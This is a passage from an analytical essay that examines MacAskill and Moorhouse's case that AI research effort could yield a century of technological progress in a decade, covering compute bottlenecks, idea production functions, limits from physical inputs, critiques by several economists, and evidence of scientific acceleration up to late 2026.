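If the loop did start, AI's learning efficiency might improve a great deal before reaching a limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that all of a person's learning up to adulthood takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴ computing operations. They expected a future model to need about 10²⁹, so if that model were only as capable as a person, it would learn 100,000 times less efficiently. They also doubt that the brain is close to the limit of efficiency, because people see far less data in a lifetime than would be ideal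 for a brain of that size.

#### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power, which doesn't grow in a feedback loop that improves only software. The historical estimates don't show how much this matters, because researchers' computers were also improving throughout the period studied. Some of the progress attributed to researchers' thinking may have come from running more and larger experiments.

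Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, considers a related case in which coding gets much faster but other work is a strict bottleneck. If people used to spend half their time on that other work, even instant coding could at most double their output. AI research would be limited in the same way if it needed thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, because extra AI researchers would add nothing once every chip was in use.

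OpenAI's experience suggests that chips are already scarce. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. It adds that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. That same month, it had to cut the computing power for training experiments on its Astra models by 59% in a week under new security rules. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, because they quickly moved other models' experiments onto the freed chips, making up for about 85% of the cut.

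Research doesn't need thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, because researchers who choose their experiments well need fewer of them. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic, and according to Lorica it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence that a shortage of chips won't stop progress soon. But a software loop would have to continue through many doublings on the same chips, and nobody has observed anything like that.

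### Growth after parity

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two further scenarios for the decade after AI research effort reaches parity with human research effort. In the conservative scenario, AI reaches parity only after training runs have stopped growing, and there is no software feedback loop. In the aggressive scenario, AI reaches parity early and there is a software feedback loop.

| | Conservative | Aggressive |
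| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | no growth | 2x a year (10³ in total) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5x a year (10⁴ in total) | 5x (10⁷) |
| Inference compute | 2x (10³) | 2.5x (10⁴) |
| AI research effort | 5x (10⁷) | 25x (10¹⁴) |

The aggressive scenario therefore only continues the growth rate they estimate for 2025, with the loop making up for slower growth in training compute. Later in the website text, they summarise the conservative scenario as a ten billion-fold increase, but their table supports a ten million-fold increase, which is a thousand times less.

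The conservative scenario is also less conservative than it looks. In it, algorithmic efficiency improves 2.5x a year even though training compute has stopped growing. In the earlier scenario without a loop, efficiency improved only 2x a year while training compute was still growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse got that 2x by tying efficiency gains to growth in compute. Under the same rule, efficiency in the conservative scenario would not improve at all.

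Inference compute also has to double every year even though a power shortage has stopped training runs from growing. That could happen if the problem is getting enough power to one enormous training run, since companies can spread inference over many smaller sites, and newer chips do more with the same electricity. But this growth would still need continued heavy investment.

Even so, the argument still holds if these numbers are much lower, without counting the feedback loop. If the square-root relation is right, a 10,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency reduces the compute needed to run a model only 100-fold, and AI research effort grows 100,000-fold in the decade. If efficiency doesn't improve at all, growth in inference compute still increases research effort 1,000-fold, which is not far above the 600-fold increase that MacAskill and Moorhouse need.

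Even with these cuts, the estimate assumes that extra AI researchers stay as useful as the first ones. If AI matches human research effort while it still does some kinds of research badly, growth in computing power won't fix that, because the models would have to learn the missing skills.

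## How much technological progress the extra effort would bring

A thousandfold increase in research effort would bring less than a thousandfold increase in progress. Research effort has grown about 20-fold since 1930 while technology has advanced at a roughly constant rate, so each step forward now takes far more work. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this with a formula from the economics of long-run growth, which still gives well over a century of progress in a decade in their conservative scenario. This result is much less secure if laboratories and experiments can't keep up with the extra thinking.

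### The idea production function

Economists call the formula an *idea production function*, because it turns research effort into growth in technology:

growth rate of A = α S^λ A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology, measured here by TFP.
- S is research effort, in human researchers or their AI equivalent.
- α is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ, set at 0.75, allows for duplicated work. With 100 times as many researchers at once, some repeat what others are doing, and technology advances only about 32 times as fast (100^0.75).
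- β, set at 2.4, allows for ideas getting harder to find. Once technology has doubled, the same research effort produces growth about five times slower (2^2.4 ≈ 5.3).

Both values come from Bloom and colleagues, who assumed 0.75 and then estimated 2.4 from historical data. When they assumed no duplication (λ = 1), they got a β of 3.1. Duplication may be less of a problem for AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent loss from duplication comes from a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession expanded. Copies of an AI model wouldn't become less able as their number rose.

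For technology to grow at a steady rate, S^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. If research effort grows 4% a year, S^λ grows about 3% (0.75 × 4%), and technology grows 1.25% (3% ÷ 2.4), which is the paper's normal pace of progress.

### What a century in a decade requires

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate the effort needed in two steps. To make technology advance ten times faster immediately, research effort must first rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5. To sustain that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow ten times faster than usual, at 40% a year, which multiplies it by 1.4^10 ≈ 29 over the decade. Multiplying the two factors gives a total increase of about 620-fold.

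AI research effort wouldn't jump 21.5-fold overnight, and the paper says that with steady growth the requirement is about one doubling a year. That is slightly too low. If effort grows steadily, so that S = e^(st) after t years, and A starts at 1, the formula has an exact solution:

A^β = 1 + (0.03 ÷ 0.75s) × (e^(0.75st) − 1)

These figures are calculations from the paper's parameters, not its own results. If research effort doubled every year, the decade would bring about 81 years of normal progress. A century of progress would require effort to grow about 2.2-fold a year, or 2,700-fold over the decade. The total is this large because steady growth puts most of the effort late in the decade. In the conservative scenario, effort rises 10 million-fold, which gives about 280 years of progress, while the paper's figure is "more than 300". With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, a century of progress would require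 only about a 900-fold rise in effort.

So the conclusion holds in the conservative scenario even with the corrections. The corrections matter if AI models stop becoming more efficient, because growth in inference compute alone would raise research effort only 1,000-fold.

### If laboratories can't keep up

So far the formula includes only thinking. Research also needs equipment, materials and people to run experiments, and these won't multiply ten million-fold in a decade. How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can make up for their shortage.

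In their main treatment of the problem, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that thinking can substitute fairly well for physical inputs. Salaries make up about 70% of spending on research and development, so they use a Cobb-Douglas function that gives thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs a weight of 0.3. With the same laboratories, ten times as much thinking then counts as about five times as much research (10^0.7), and there is no ceiling on how much research more thinking can add. Their two-step method now gives a requirement of about 7,400-fold, within the 10,000-fold they allow for physical obstacles. With steady growth, the requirement is about 80,000-fold, which exceeds their allowance but is still far below 10 million.

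| Growth in research effort over the decade | Years of normal progress, thinking alone | Years of normal progress, physical inputs fixed at a 30% share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million-fold (conservative scenario) | 280 | 171 |
| 100,000-fold (same, with the square-root relation for running costs) | 176 | 103 |
| 1,000-fold (inference compute alone) | 81 | 46 |

A footnote in the paper gives a more pessimistic model, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell. AI researchers would start with work that can be done in parallel. As their numbers grew, more of the remaining work would be experiments that have to be run one after another, which extra researchers could not speed up. In this model, each tenfold increase in effort raises the growth rate by the same amount, about 1.7 times today's rate. A 10 million-fold increase therefore raises growth to about 13 times today's rate, before ideas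 get harder to find.

Even that overstates the progress, because growth would reach 13 times today's rate only at the end of the decade. Growth would average about seven times today's rate, giving 70 years of progress. Restoring the paper's β cuts this to about 38 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on this model "the case no longer seems clear".

The gain is smaller still if physical inputs are fixed and hard to replace. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*, which is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same 30% share for physical inputs, unlimited thinking can raise effective research only 3.3-fold (1 ÷ 0.3). After allowing for duplicated work, technology advances at most about 2.5 times as fast, so a decade would bring less than 25 years of progress.

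### Can better thinking get round the obstacles?

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to think the physical limits are looser than this. AI researchers could mine existing data and replace some experiments with simulations, for example in materials science and robotics. When experiments are scarce, it becomes worth devoting millions of years of research labour to designing the best ones and analysing the results. A single AI researcher could also master many fields, or work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes.

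These are good reasons to expect more from each experiment, but how much more is hard to estimate. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, did in one. But knowing a protein's structure is only one part of designing a drug, and drug development as a whole has not sped up nearly as much.

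MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect much more investment in laboratories, with people and later robots running the experiments. This could raise the 2.5x ceiling, but with an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold speed-up would need at least 6.5 times today's physical inputs at the start of the decade, rising to nearly 190 times by the end because ideas keep getting harder to find. Research is roughly 3% of the economy and its physical inputs perhaps 1%, so at today's prices the final year's inputs would cost more than the whole economy now produces. In that case, a century of progress in a decade would depend on the industrial explosion, which they treat as a consequence of rapid technological progress.

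MacAskill and Moorhouse's remaining reply is that overall progress is an average across fields. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, the world could still get a century's worth from mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments. This argument works for a loose idea of progress but less well for total factor productivity because, as they note, a sector that becomes much more productive can shrink as a share of the economy. American farming shrank in this way and now accounts for less than 1% of the country's output.

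### How much of research AI would have to take over

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models bottlenecks by dividing research into tasks, where the tasks that go badly hold back the whole project. His main examples use an elasticity of 0.5, close to the median estimate from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. However, that study examined how the members of a research team combine, rather than how thinking combines with equipment.

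Machines and other non-labour inputs make up about a third of research spending. If all of them became infinitely productive while people kept their current tasks, progress would speed up only 2.25-fold. If AI could do just half of the non-labour tasks, the speed-up would be at most 1.44-fold.

Much larger gains are possible once AI takes over work that people do now. Even if machines were infinitely productive, automating a quarter of human research tasks would allow at most a fourfold speed-up. A tenfold speed-up would require automating about half of them, and automating 90% would allow at most a 225-fold speed-up. Benjamin Jones therefore thinks the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them.

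This gives some support to MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose stronger description of parity has AI doing almost all of the thinking. But the 225-fold figure also assumes that equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators becomes infinitely productive. If AI did every human task at no cost while the other third of research stayed as it is, the same model would give a ninefold speed-up. That is far above 2.5x because laboratories could spend the salaries they save on more equipment, and because the model has no penalty for duplicated work.

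Benjamin Jones adds that the economy has its own bottlenecks. Rapid progress in software does little for overall productivity if housing, care and transport improve slowly, so AI would have to speed up research in most fields. He thinks speed-ups of 1.2 or 1.5 times may be much more feasible than tenfold ones, and points out that even the smaller speed-ups would transform living standards over the long run.

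### Whether research is the main route to growth

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett question the focus on research. They estimate that research and development produced about 0.4 percentage points of the 0.8% yearly growth in US total factor productivity between 1988 and 2022. The rest came from sources such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

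The paper's formula attributes all TFP growth to research. If research accounts for only half and the other sources continue as before, a tenfold speed-up in research's contribution raises TFP growth 5.5-fold, so ten years would bring 55 years of progress. AI might well improve management and spread knowledge faster too, but the formula doesn't cover that.

Erdil and Barnett also think research is unusually hard to automate fully. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six required abstract reasoning alone. Some of the others, such as planning studies, seem within reach of an AI that can manage long projects, but handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples can't be done remotely. They expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can do all of a scientist's work. They think the main boost to growth will come from automating labour throughout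 the economy, which could make growth ten times faster or more.

So they disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse more about how growth would speed up than about how fast it could become. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they don't assume that most AI will do research. They concentrate on the part that does because new technology has historically created many of the problems worth preparing for. For their purposes, a little weapons research could matter more than automating every shop and office. This is a reasonable argument for the paper's focus on research, but it doesn't justify the assumption that all TFP growth comes from research.

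### More research without more progress

In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) doubt that extra output would help even in science. The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, as far as anyone can measure, stayed constant or slowed. They compare producing more research with AI to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a toll booth.

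MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula already allows for research becoming less productive, but it treats the decline as a fact of nature and assumes that more effort always helps at least a little. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute more of the decline to how science works. Researchers can read only so many papers, so when many more are published, attention shifts towards work that is already famous. Universities reward publication, which favours safe projects. AI can make both problems worse, and it adds errors of its own. Even before generative AI, mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers across 30 fields.

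There is some evidence of this narrowing. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes a study by Evans and colleagues, which found that scientists who use AI publish more, are cited more and are promoted sooner, but their work clusters around a smaller set of popular questions. These are correlations, and ambitious scientists may simply be quicker to adopt AI.

The objection is strongest for academic science in the next few years. AI researchers could read every paper in a field, so limited attention would matter less if they also chose what to work on. Companies, which produce much of the technology that raises TFP, have more reason to catch mistakes because a faulty product loses customers. But if human reviewers and funding bodies still have to approve each step, extra AI researchers could mostly add to the work waiting for approval.

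### What had sped up by late 2026

MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted that fields which depend on reasoning or simulation would speed up most, and this looks right for mathematics and theoretical computer science. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

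The Oxford mathematician András Juhász described mathematics as "in turmoil" in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), and observed that, unlike most sciences, it is not experimental. So an AI mathematician does not have to wait for laboratory experiments, and a computer can check a formal proof.

Ordinary mathematicians were also taking up AI quickly. In *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, Abrishami found that the share of preprints (papers released before peer review) acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. In August, 6% of math preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. In *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, Abrishami reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged language models, almost as many as acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Authors may have become more willing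 to admit using AI, and an acknowledgement can mean anything from polishing a paragraph to finding the main result.

Wider signs of faster science were hard to find. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined about 70,000 arXiv papers and found that the number of papers about AI had grown rapidly, with little growth elsewhere. Papers didn't contain more theorems, figures or tables than before. An AI review of 4,800 proofs found no fall in errors, and if anything a rise in 2025. But Brand published this in June, before most of the increase in AI use that Abrishami measured, and counts of papers and theorems don't measure the importance of a result like Navier–Stokes.

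TFP figures couldn't settle the question yet either. By the paper's formula, AI that added a tenth to the world's research effort would raise TFP growth only from 1.25% to about 1.34%, a change too small to distinguish from normal variation. Even if AI research effort matched human effort, doubling the total, growth would rise to just 2.1%. MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow for a lag of a few years between research and its effect on technology, which would delay a century's worth of progress in a decade but not prevent it.

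### How confident the authors are

After weighing the physical obstacles, MacAskill and Moorhouse judge it "more likely than not" that AI will bring a century of progress, or far more, in a decade. They assume that AI keeps scaling and that the world doesn't agree to slow it down. They are firmer in their announcement of the paper, writing that "we should still expect" very rapid progress once AI can replace human researchers, even if computing power stops growing soon. Moorhouse was more guarded in his reply to Fodor, where he called it "plausible, though not overwhelmingly likely" that AI would greatly speed up technology and growth after parity, perhaps tenfold.
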